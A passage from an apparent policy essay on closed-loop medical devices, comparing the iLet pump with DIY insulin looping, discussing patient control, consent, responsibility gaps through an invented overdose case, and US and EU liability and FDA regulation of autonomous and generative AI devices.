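But the lack of settings has an advantage. According to a journal editorial on the trial, quoted in MedTech Dive, the complexity of existing systems has often stopped primary care doctors from prescribing them. A pump that needs only a body weight could reach patients who live far from a diabetes specialist and may have had no automation before.

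### Looping

"Looping" gives users nearly the opposite arrangement. According to The Hospitalist (2022), Dana Lewis, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and her partner helped develop an algorithm that linked an older insulin pump to a glucose sensor. In 2015 they published the code so anyone could build a similar system. Loopers choose the hardware, install the software and tune its settings themselves.

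| | iLet | Looping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To start | Enter body weight | Build the system and enter insulin settings |
| At meals | "Usual", "more" or "less" | Enter the carbohydrates |
| Glucose target | Three choices, 10 mg/dL apart | User decides |
| If the user disagrees with a dose | She can't change it | She can override it |

The CREATE trial tested an open-source insulin delivery system in 97 children and adults. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) reports that over 24 weeks, time in the target glucose range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% with an ordinary pump and sensor. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, and no one in either group had severe low blood sugar. Everyone in the open-source group used the same app, pump and sensor, but people at home choose their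 own combinations, so their results may vary more.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed 558 people who used one of these systems at home. Over six months, 35 of them had a total of 51 episodes of severe low blood sugar, only one of which the researchers attributed to the system. That attribution is hard to interpret when users choose the settings. If a woman enters a correction factor that is too aggressive, the software can work properly and still give her enough insulin to make her lose consciousness.

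Loopers also take on work that a company would otherwise do. Hansen and Langstrup interviewed three Danish users. One of them, Hannah, had to stop looping after salt water rusted the device that relayed her sensor's signal. Another, Jesper, ran through "many mental checklists" of chargers and backup equipment before leaving the house. He accepted this work partly because using his phone didn't make him stand out.

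The third user, Sofia, gave up looping at first because she couldn't stop looking at her numbers and envied the successes that other users described online. She later tried again with new settings, and they worked well. On hikes, she started with cautious settings but later switched the pump off for the first two hours, because she saw in her data that her glucose dropped then. An iLet user can raise her target to 130 at most and can't program the pump with what she has learned about her own hikes.

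ACP noted in January 2023 that do-it-yourself automated insulin systems had no FDA approval, so patients needed clinicians who were willing to learn about them. A patient who uses one without such a clinician has more control over her settings, but fewer people to warn her if a setting is bad.

### Setting doses or not having to

The iLet and looping divide opinion because looping gives users control over their doses, while the iLet gives them control over whether they have to think about doses. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, argue that people with type 1 diabetes do better when they can make treatment decisions themselves instead of waiting for occasional appointments. This is a good argument against depending on a clinic, but a weaker one against the iLet, whose users don't have to wait for appointments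 either.

The trials can't show which design is better. Both systems increased time in range by a similar amount, but the patients and comparison groups were different. Two people with the same glucose levels could also prefer opposite designs if one enjoys adjusting the system and the other wants to forget about diabetes.

A patient has enough control if she can choose between real alternatives and change her mind later. A list of products isn't enough if she doesn't know how to manage without her current device. A teenager who has used an iLet since she was eight may never have learned to count carbohydrates or work out a correction dose, so giving up the pump would mean learning to treat her diabetes from scratch. Her clinic should keep a current plan for injections and let her practise it once or twice a year. A looper also needs such a plan in case her phone breaks.

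The choice also depends on where the patient lives. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from China, notes that no commercial closed-loop system was approved or on sale there, so patients who wanted one had to build it. Presumably, some of them didn't want to tune an algorithm.

### Stimulation that responds to brain activity

A brain stimulator makes control harder to define, because it acts on the organ the patient uses to decide what she wants. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, define personal autonomy as arising from the experience that one's motives and actions match, ideally in line with one's lasting values. By this definition, a patient can gain autonomy without touching the controls if the stimulator calms her tremor, because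 her hand then does what she intends. She can also lose autonomy under settings she chose herself, if she starts gambling for reasons she doesn't recognise as her own.

Kellmeyer and colleagues worry that a patient's autonomy may shrink as her device's autonomy grows, especially if the software learns and its engineers can't fully predict what it will do. They suggest that an epilepsy implant could show her a "traffic light" for the risk of a seizure, so she could, for example, get off a ladder when it turned red. They acknowledge that some patients would prefer an implant that works without interrupting them.

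A traffic-light display of seizure risk is useful only if it seldom changes colour. Suppose an implant responds to 500 suspicious patterns a day, two of which would otherwise have become seizures. A warning for each pattern would interrupt the patient about every three minutes, and 498 of the warnings would be needless. It would be better to warn patients only when the risk is high enough to act on, and to let them turn the warnings off.

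A published reply, *Closed-Loop Medical Devices Might Reduce Iatrogenic Loss of Autonomous Action Selection* (2017), argues that these devices could restore agency. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment.) It cites a study in which constant stimulation for Parkinson's disease made patients worse at holding back a response. A device that stimulates only when necessary might weaken this ability less. For such a patient, the device should be compared with the constant stimulator she would otherwise have, not with a healthy brain. Researchers could find out whether adaptive stimulation helps in this way by testing the same patients' self-control under both kinds.

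Of the researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control, but not all of them wanted patients to have more control. One thought that patients might feel a computer was controlling them. Another pointed out that patients in these trials can switch to constant stimulation at any time. Some wanted to restrict the control given to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose electrodes may stimulate part of the brain's reward system, in case they overused the stimulation. Muñoz and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which most patients with constant stimulators preferred clinicians to control the settings.

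If a patient and her clinician agree on a range of settings, its upper limit can guard against overuse, and she can still turn the current down whenever she likes. The clinician should need her permission to change the settings, except in an emergency they have discussed beforehand.

Published trials contain little about any of this. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop neurotechnology and found only one with a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. The researchers may still have considered ethics, since a paper about seizure counts may have no room to discuss it. It is more worrying that only 15 studies measured quality of life after treatment and none evaluated how the device affected patients' sense of identity.

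Patients' reasons can surprise researchers who ask about them. One patient in the review had a stimulator for tremor but chose not to activate it because of worry about frequent surgery to replace the battery. In a trial that measured only tremor, this would count as a treatment failure, although the patient's choice was sensible.

### Refusing when no human can take over

Ploug and Holm proposed a right to refuse in 2020. For a device that acts alone, the value of that right depends on what the patient can do instead. A patient who refuses an automated insulin pump can dose the insulin herself. But a cardiologist can't always be with her to decide when she needs a shock, so if she refuses to let a defibrillator decide, she has to go without shocks at home unless a bystander brings an external defibrillator.

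A patient's right to refuse a device is separate from any claim that the health system owes her a human decision instead. She can refuse even if there is no alternative, because patients can refuse treatment that would save their lives. Providing a human decision costs money, so the claim to one can't be unlimited, but it is often affordable for decisions that don't have to be made quickly. Suppose a clinic has 400 patients who could use dosing software, and 20 refuse. A weekly 15-minute call to each would take a nurse five hours a week. If 160 refused, the calls would take 40 hours, and the clinic would need another full-time nurse.

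Even a clinic that can't afford this should make sure that a patient who refuses the software is no worse off than she was before it arrived. If she used to see a nurse every three months, she should still be able to. Otherwise she has no real choice, because the clinic has taken away the human alternative.

### Switching off shocks near death

A patient may welcome a defibrillator at 60 and want its shocks switched off at 78, when she is dying of cancer. Heart rhythms often become unstable near death, and the device will keep treating them by the same rules. It may shock her repeatedly while her family watches, and prolong her life by a few hours she didn't want.

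A clinician can switch off a defibrillator's shocks quickly and painlessly by reprogramming the device, and can leave its pacing on so that the change itself doesn't stop the patient's heart. If a dangerous rhythm occurs later, she will probably die of it. Some doctors and families feel that switching off the shocks amounts to killing her. But she could have refused the implant, and it would be strange if she lost the right to refuse its shocks because it was already in her chest. If she changes her mind, the clinician can switch them back on.

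Most of the trouble arises because doctors and patients wait too long to discuss switching off an implanted defibrillator's shocks. An order not to attempt resuscitation guides staff but doesn't reprogram the implant. A patient who signs one and goes home to die could still receive a shock on a weekend night, when nobody with the equipment to switch the shocks off is available. Her cardiologist should explain before the implant operation that she can have the shocks switched off later, and raise it again when the battery needs replacing or her health gets much worse. If she is dying at home, the care team can leave a magnet that suspends the shocks and show her family where to place it.

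If a patient can no longer speak for herself, her doctors should look for what she said earlier and ask the person she chose to represent her. That person's task is to report what she would have wanted, even if that is hard for them to accept.

### Children, and adults who cannot consent

Parents decide for young children, but children can take part in the decision long before they can make it. In the iLet trial, parents gave consent and the children gave assent, meaning they agreed in terms they could understand. A six-year-old can understand that the pump gives her medicine and that she must tell an adult if it beeps. At 15 she may understand it better than her parents, and may not want them to see her glucose readings while she is at a party. The clinic should review the arrangement, including who receives her data, with her again as she grows up, and ask for her own consent when she becomes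 an adult.

Parents have more freedom to choose a device that their child can later give up. Schulz, Harzheim and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects*, note that surgeons can now give cochlear implants to babies under six months old, although people have argued for decades about whether deafness is a disability or a culture. An insulin pump raises no such dispute and comes off in seconds. A brain stimulator requires surgery and might affect a child's developing personality, so parents and doctors should have much stronger evidence before choosing one.

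During the school day, other adults take over a child's diabetes care from the parents. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a survey of 104 school nurses that raised the question of whether the nurse should be responsible for a child's self-built system. Parents who build one can accept its risks for their child, but that doesn't make a nurse competent to run it. The parents and the school need to agree on a simple plan that covers points such as when to disconnect the pump and whom to phone.

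Adults who lack the capacity to consent may still be able to object. Suppose a man agreed to an insulin pump before he developed dementia, and now pulls it off every evening. His earlier consent shows that he valued good glucose control, but it doesn't justify holding him down to reattach the pump. His family and doctors should first find out whether the pump hurts or frightens him. If he keeps removing it, one injection a day and a higher glucose target may suit him better, even if his readings get worse.

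Kellmeyer and colleagues describe patients who can't start a conversation or explain their reasons but can still show assent or dissent. Brain-computer interfaces could help some completely paralysed people do more by turning their brain signals into letters. But the software may guess some letters, and a wrong guess could turn a refusal into consent. Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest giving the patient the final say over the text, so she would confirm the finished sentence before anyone acted on it.

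## Who is responsible when a device acting alone does harm?

Ruth, an invented patient with type 1 diabetes, goes to bed wearing an automated insulin pump. Overnight, her glucose sensor drifts until it reads 90 mg/dL too high, slowly enough to look like a real rise. At two in the morning her true glucose is 110, the sensor shows 200, and the pump gives her 1.08 units of insulin. At three the sensor shows 186, and the pump adds 0.43 units. In the simplified dosing model from earlier, those two doses are enough to lower her glucose to about 34 mg/dL. Her husband finds her having a seizure at half past six. She recovers, but she has broken her shoulder and can't work for two months.

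The pump stayed within its settings all night. Five parties might still have prevented the harm.

| Party | Its part in what happened | What might have prevented the seizure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump maker | Let the pump give corrections at night based on one sensor | A lower cap on overnight corrections |
| Sensor supplier | Sold a sensor that drifted | Stricter factory testing |
| Ruth's doctor | Chose the correction factor eight months earlier | A more cautious factor at night |
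| Clinic | Received an alert on Friday afternoon about an unstable sensor signal, which nobody read | A phone call that evening |
| Ruth | Silenced a "check sensor" alarm at bedtime, after two false ones that week | A finger-prick test |

The signal steadied soon after Ruth silenced the alarm, so the pump went on using it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in cases like this there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn as they operate, so that their makers can't predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the officer who sent it, and punishing the weapon would be meaningless. Applied to Ruth, the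 argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she controlled what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The pump's two doses caused Ruth's seizure.
3. Nobody controlled those doses when the pump gave them.
4. Nobody could have foreseen them.
5. The pump can't be responsible, because it can't understand what it did or answer for it.
6. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

People are usually responsible for a harm if they could foresee that kind of harm, even if they couldn't foresee the particular event. Nobody could have known that Ruth's sensor would drift that night, but the maker knew that sensors sometimes read too high, as past recalls show, and that the pump would respond with insulin. Similarly, a driver who ignores her worn brakes is responsible for the crash, even though she couldn't have known which street it would happen on.

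The same goes for control. Engineers had chosen the rule the pump followed and could have chosen another, even though none of them was controlling it at two in the morning. Matthias's argument is stronger for software that keeps learning after it is sold, because the maker may not even know what kind of mistake to expect. Ruth's pump follows a fixed rule, so anyone with her readings and settings could have calculated both doses.

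Kellmeyer and colleagues describe a medical version of the problem, which they call an "accountability gap". For example, they cite observational studies in which implantable defibrillators gave up to 13% of patients unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misread the heart rhythm. A patient with no say over a shock can't be accountable for its consequences, and they consider the question of who is accountable largely unresolved. In *Mind the accountability gap*, Kellmeyer lists insulin pumps among the devices that raise the same issue. He suggests that a patient's accountability may shrink as she hands over decisions, and asks whether it passes to the engineer, the maker or the regulator, or spreads so widely that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

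Sharing responsibility doesn't have to make anyone less responsible. If two nurses each fail to check a dose because they assume the other has done it, both are at fault.

Kellmeyer and colleagues also argue that a patient in the loop bears more responsibility than one outside it. Someone who stays on a ladder after her epilepsy implant shows her a red warning light may be accountable. By that reasoning Ruth is partly responsible, because she silenced an alarm. But a warning should count against a patient only if it gave her a real chance to prevent the harm. Ruth's came after two false alarms in a week and didn't mention that the pump might give her too much insulin. If any warning shifted responsibility to the patient, makers could protect themselves by adding alarms, and patients would take less notice of each one.

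### The decision to use the device

Somebody decided to sell Ruth's pump, her doctor prescribed it, and the clinic agreed to support it. They had time to think, so they can be responsible for the foreseeable results of their decisions even if they had no control over a particular dose. Kellmeyer and colleagues acknowledge a similar reply, that engineers decide how much freedom to give a system and so arguably remain accountable however autonomous it becomes.

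Two philosophers have challenged the gap argument more generally. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. For instance, besides blaming someone, people can ask her to explain herself or put things right. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be a problem.

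The reply works well when applied to the maker of Ruth's pump, because the company chose to let the pump give corrections from a single sensor while its user slept. Ruth is entitled to hear the company's reasons, which may be good ones, since few people would want to be woken for a finger-prick test before every correction.

Ruth's doctor was probably right to prescribe the pump, given how well such pumps do in trials, even though it turned out badly. She owes Ruth an explanation of the settings she chose, but she doesn't deserve blame for the seizure unless those settings were careless.

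### Four kinds of responsibility

Filippo Santoni de Sio, who also co-wrote the definition of meaningful human control, argues with Giulio Mecacci in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people use the word "responsibility" for several different things. A device can leave a gap in one of them without affecting the rest, and each gap needs its own remedy. In Ruth's case:

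- *Culpability* means deserving blame. If the sensor supplier skipped a factory test to save money, it is culpable. If the sensor passed every reasonable test and drifted anyway, perhaps nobody is. Only an investigation can settle this.
- *Moral accountability* means being able to explain to Ruth what happened and why. For this, the pump has to keep a record of its readings and doses, and somebody at the clinic has to be able to interpret it.
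- *Public accountability* means answering to the public as well as to the patient. Makers can do this by reporting such harms to a regulator that publishes them.
- *Active responsibility* means knowing beforehand that it is your job to prevent a harm. The clinic can meet this by naming the person who reads alerts on a Friday evening.

Finding someone to blame closes only the first of these gaps. If the clinic dismisses the nurse who was on duty, Ruth still won't know why the pump gave her the insulin, other patients will still be wearing the same kind of sensor, and nobody will have the job of reading next Friday's alerts.

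### When nobody deserves blame

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses may feel guilty for years. Danaher thinks leaving some of these choices to machines can relieve people of that burden.

The maker of Ruth's pump faced a similar but milder choice. Suppose a lower cap on overnight corrections would have prevented 5 severe lows a year among its users but caused 20 emergencies from untreated high glucose. Either cap would have led to some harm, so if the maker studied the risks carefully and chose the cap that did less, blaming it for Ruth's seizure would be unreasonable.

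Danaher's argument helps less than it may seem, because people chose the cap and Ruth can ask them why. A company also has an interest in describing its own trade-offs as tragic, and would be more believable if it published its reasoning before anyone was hurt. Even if nobody deserves blame, Ruth still has a broken shoulder and no pay for two months.

### Why the nearest clinician gets the blame

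In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the system in a similar way.

In Ruth's case, that person would probably be the nurse who handles the clinic's alerts. Suppose she received 120 alerts that Friday, each took three minutes to read properly, and she had two hours. She could read 40, so each alert had a one-in-three chance of being read. Afterwards, everyone knows which alert mattered, and her failure to open it looks like negligence. Her name is also in the records, while the engineers who chose the pump's rules work for another company. Blaming "human error" suits both the pump's maker and her managers,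 because neither then has to change anything.

Medical Economics (2025) reported that physicians and health systems carry most of the liability for AI, while manufacturers are comparatively sheltered from it. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that providers remain the liable party in most US states. He also describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

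A fairer approach is to match responsibility to what each party could do. The American Medical Association (AMA) proposed something close to this in a non-binding governance framework on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a party's share of the accountability should depend on how much authority and control it had, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have stopped or limited the harm. The nurse had some ability to prevent Ruth's seizure but very little control over how many alerts arrived or how long she had to read them. The manager who gave her two hours had much more control.

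One way to test whether the nurse deserves blame is to imagine another competent nurse with the same 120 alerts and the same two hours. If the second nurse would probably have missed Ruth's alert too, the clinic should change the workload before it disciplines anyone. But if the first nurse opened the alert, understood it and closed it because she wanted to go home, she deserves blame. The same test can count against doctors. If Ruth's doctor had typed 15 instead of 50 as the correction factor, the first dose would have been 3.6 units, and a faulty sensor would do little to excuse the doctor's error.

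### What Ruth would have to prove

Ruth can claim compensation in two main ways. One is a negligence claim, in which she has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and harmed her as a result. To succeed against the clinic, she would need evidence of how quickly a competent clinic reads such alerts and evidence that a call would have reached her in time.

Product liability depends more on the product than on anyone's conduct. In the United States, if a manufacturing fault in the sensor caused the harm, the supplier is usually liable even if it took every care. A design defect is harder to prove. Many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which for Ruth could mean paying experts to testify about dosing algorithms.

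Makers of prescription devices have another defence in much of the United States. They can generally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then supposed to advise the patient. This rule suits Ruth's pump less well than it suits a drug whose risks a doctor considers before prescribing it, because the danger from the pump arose months later, while her doctor was asleep.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warned that patients might struggle to find out how an AI system works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the system caused the harm (The Guardian, 2025). The companies and hospitals involved may also blame one another, or already have contracts that shift liability between them.

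Ruth therefore needs the pump's log of readings, doses, alarms and software versions, which the maker probably holds. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that existing case law lets courts draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information within its control. If the maker deleted its logs after 30 days, for example, a court could infer that the logs would have helped Ruth.

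She could also prove everything that happened and still receive no compensation. All glucose sensors are occasionally wrong. If hers met its accuracy standard but gave one of the rare bad readings the standard allows, a court might find neither a defect nor carelessness. A no-fault fund could compensate her. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. If five of every 100,000 pump users suffered losses of $60,000 each year, a fund would cost about $3 per user a year, plus administration. Devices that produce more claims should carry a higher levy, or their makers would have less reason to improve them.

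### When FDA approval blocks a claim

In the United States, Ruth's rights also depend on how her pump reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law generally bars state-law claims about the safety of a device with full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A patient can still sue under state law if the maker violated FDA requirements, for instance by departing from the approved manufacturing process.

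The FDA clears many devices through a shorter review, as substantially equivalent to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker, the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims against the maker of such a device because the FDA had mainly compared it with older devices and had not imposed specific requirements on its design.

Control-IQ+ and UpDoc went through the shorter regulatory route, while implantable defibrillators need full approval. Patients may therefore have a claim over the device's design if a pump gives them too much insulin, but may not have one if a defibrillator shocks them needlessly, even though they have even less chance to stop the shock.

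Justice Scalia defended the rule in *Riegel* by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it may punish a design that does more good than harm. That is a real danger with defibrillators. But the FDA approves a device largely on what is known before its sale, and many faults appear only afterwards. The rule also leaves a few injured patients to bear the losses from a device that benefits everyone else. If juries can't be trusted to weigh those benefits, a compensation fund would be a better response than giving injured patients nothing.

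### The EU's new product liability rules

Patients in the European Union will soon have a stronger position. The revised Product Liability Directive has been in force since December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If Ruth lived in the EU and had bought her pump in 2025, the 1985 rules would still cover it. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the new directive.

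Several of its changes would help a patient like Ruth:

- Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the pump or on a remote server.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces, and for failing to supply an update that safety requires.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the patient shows that this is likely.

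If both the sensor and the pump were defective, Ruth could claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost between them. The companies wouldn't owe her less because the clinic failed to read an alert. But a court might reduce her compensation because she silenced her alarm, since it can do so when the injured person was also at fault.

If Ruth threw the sensor away, a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice helps her. The case concerned pacemakers and defibrillators from groups with an unusually high risk of failure. The Court ruled that judges could treat any device in such a group as defective without proof that the device itself had a fault. By the same reasoning, Ruth might need to show only that her sensor came from a batch with a similarly high risk.

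The directive doesn't cover negligence by a clinic or doctor, which remains a matter for national law. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, a 2025 World Health Organization survey of its European region found that only four countries had liability standards for errors by AI systems. The article proposes that developers, health systems and clinicians share liability, but its proposal also requires a clinician to still make the final decision on every treatment, a condition no automated insulin pump could meet.

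### Makers that accept liability

Some makers of autonomous software have offered to take responsibility for its mistakes. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-disease system that Abramoff, Tobey and Char describe, accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019, the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do both. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, also has malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that this might signal more shared liability to come.

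A company can more easily accept liability for reading an image, because it controls most of what happens between the photograph and the diagnosis. The maker of Ruth's pump relies on another company's sensor and on settings that her doctor chose. It could still promise to compensate any patient harmed by a dose within those settings, then recover the money from the supplier if the sensor was at fault. Ruth could then claim from one company instead of facing five parties that blame each other. But a maker with this much liability might refuse to sell to riskier patients, or take settings away from users who want them.

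Doctors and hospitals want developers to take more responsibility, whether or not developers volunteer for it. The FDA (2026) invited comments until 19 October on its discussion paper about generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA's House of Delegates went further in November. It adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, and that the law should protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice.

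These groups would benefit from the changes they propose, but their argument is sound for faults a clinician can't see. Ruth's doctor had no way to test the sensor, but its supplier did. The argument is much weaker for settings a doctor enters or alerts a clinic agrees to read. The FDA can do only part of what the groups want. It can require makers to provide better evidence and monitoring, but courts and legislatures decide who compensates patients.

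Contracts can undo any decision about who is liable. In *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, Bruce (2026) reports that the AMA's October liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can require a clinic to reimburse the maker for patients' claims. Suppose harms like Ruth's cost the pump maker $300,000 a year, and a better sensor check would prevent them for $200,000 a year. The maker would save money by adding the check. If clinics have agreed to cover the claims, the maker loses that incentive, and the clinics can't add the check themselves.

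Liability could also move to the maker in stages, as clinicians stop reviewing the device's decisions. While a physician still approves each renewal in Utah's pilot, she can fairly share responsibility for a mistake that she had the information and time to catch. Once physicians only check a sample afterwards, Doctronic should bear nearly all the liability for the renewals they don't see. Ruth's pump would start at that last stage, because nobody could review its doses in advance. Before asking for physician review to end, a company would have to consider whether it is willing to pay for the mistakes that physicians would have caught.

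## What do current rules allow?

Two sets of rules apply to a device that acts without clinician review. Product rules determine whether a company may sell it, and professional rules determine who may practise medicine, which includes diagnosing illness and prescribing drugs. In the United States, the FDA oversees devices and the states license clinicians. EU law covers devices in the European Union, but each member country decides who may practise.

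A device that acts without clinician review raises questions of professional licensing as well as product regulation because, unlike a scalpel in a surgeon's hand, it makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make. Insulin pumps mostly avoid the licensing question because a clinician prescribes the pump, and the law treats the doses that follow as part of the treatment she ordered. Utah had to waive its licensing rule for Doctronic because the software itself authorises the prescription. The law's treatment of these devices depends more on who gives the order than on how much the software decides. A pump can therefore change the dose of a dangerous drug 288 times a day without special permission, while Doctronic's software needs it to renew an antihistamine.

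### How the FDA authorises closed-loop devices

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Implantable defibrillators are in Class III and need full premarket approval. Most automated insulin systems are now in Class II. The FDA authorised one of these, Control-IQ, in 2019 through the De Novo route, which is for moderate-risk devices with no existing equivalent. Later systems can reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to one already on sale.

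Class II devices must still meet conditions specific to their type. For pumps that take instructions from a separate dosing algorithm, these include keeping treatment safe when the connection drops and storing a record of critical events.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives makers broader advice. It isn't binding, and it covers insulin systems, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and other devices that adjust treatment using a sensor. Makers should analyse hazards from the patient's body, the device and the people using it. Several of the recommendations address problems that insulin pumps have had in practice:

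- *Missing information.* If clinicians normally assess the whole patient but the device uses a single measurement, the maker should identify that difference.
- *Borrowed parts.* A maker that uses another company's sensor should study that sensor's recalls and injury reports, and consider how a fault would matter once the sensor controls treatment.
- *Changes by suppliers.* The maker needs a process for noticing when a supplier changes a part, and for checking that the whole system still works.
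- *Inattentive users.* The maker should plan for people who trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to treat her by hand.

These devices adjust treatment automatically by definition, so the FDA doesn't ask a clinician to approve each adjustment. It accepts that people will pay less attention and asks makers to design for that, which is more realistic than relying on a reviewer. But the FDA warns that implants may raise further issues, and it gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. A maker that wants to replace a fixed dosing rule with one learned from data has to discuss its plans with the agency.

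### Changes agreed in advance

Device makers used to need a new application for most significant software changes. A 2022 law lets them instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application, like the agreed list of changes and tests in UpDoc's clearance.

Tests need to compare each new version with the one the FDA examined, as well as with the version it replaces. Suppose a plan allows any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the previous version. Five updates in a row could each pass and still leave the device 5 points less accurate than the one the FDA examined.

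### Software outside the FDA's rules

Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must serve health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that tells patients what to do or acts by itself doesn't qualify.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the agency still separates exempt software from regulated devices, but is now more lenient about software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption depends on whether a clinician is able to check the recommendation, so a tool can stay unregulated even if busy doctors accept nearly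 everything it suggests without checking.

Separate guidance in January loosened the rules for wellness products. Some wearables that estimate blood pressure or glucose without piercing the skin can now avoid review if the maker doesn't offer them for managing a disease and they don't prompt specific medical action. Wellness products can come close to treatment. In an earlier case reported by MedTech Dive, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

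MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are also outside the FDA's current oversight. A patient who asks one how much insulin to take may get a dose from software that no regulator has examined. If she uses UpDoc, her doctor has to set the plan and the FDA has reviewed the calculator. This difference in oversight probably matters more to patients than any fine distinction between classes of authorised device.

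### The FDA's discussion paper

Device makers do not have to follow the FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI, which the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, says the agency eventually aims to issue formal guidance.

Besides describing two axes of risk, the FDA's paper proposes assessing generative AI somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Testers can't try every conversation that a patient might have with a language model, but the FDA points out that clinicians are "not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter" either (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*). Doctors take examinations and then work under supervision. The equivalents for software would be benchmarking, with standard tests of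 knowledge, reasoning and safety, and then "clinical confirmation". Lenz lists options for this second step, including running the device on old patient records, letting it make decisions that nobody carries out, and testing it with actors who play patients.

The comparison with doctors is useful but limited. A doctor who passes a hard examination can almost certainly do simpler things, such as notice that a patient has given her weight in pounds, but a language model might pass the same examination and get the weight wrong. Benchmarks therefore need to include easy tasks where mistakes are dangerous, as well as difficult ones.

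The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If none of 300 trial patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. With 3,000 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%. If 20,000 people used the device in its first year, up to about 200 could be seriously harmed after the smaller trial, compared with about 20 after the larger one. Accepting the smaller trial makes sense if patients badly need the device and monitoring would detect the harm after a handful of cases, but it makes little sense if the maker reports only once a year.

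Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar exchange for some devices, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. The paper's monitoring methods include repeated benchmarking and clinicians' review of sampled cases. Small samples would have the same weakness here as in any other audit.

Some makers build their products on another company's language model and may know little about how it works. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA suggests developers of such models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. This would help reviewers, but the information would be of limited use if the developer changed the model without updating the file.

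*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes the submission from ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association. Like the provider groups, ATA Action called for manufacturer accountability. It also called for change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Telemedicine companies would benefit from the relaxed rules, but a joint sandbox could at least address product regulation and the right to practise at the same time.

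### A pilot that comes before authorisation
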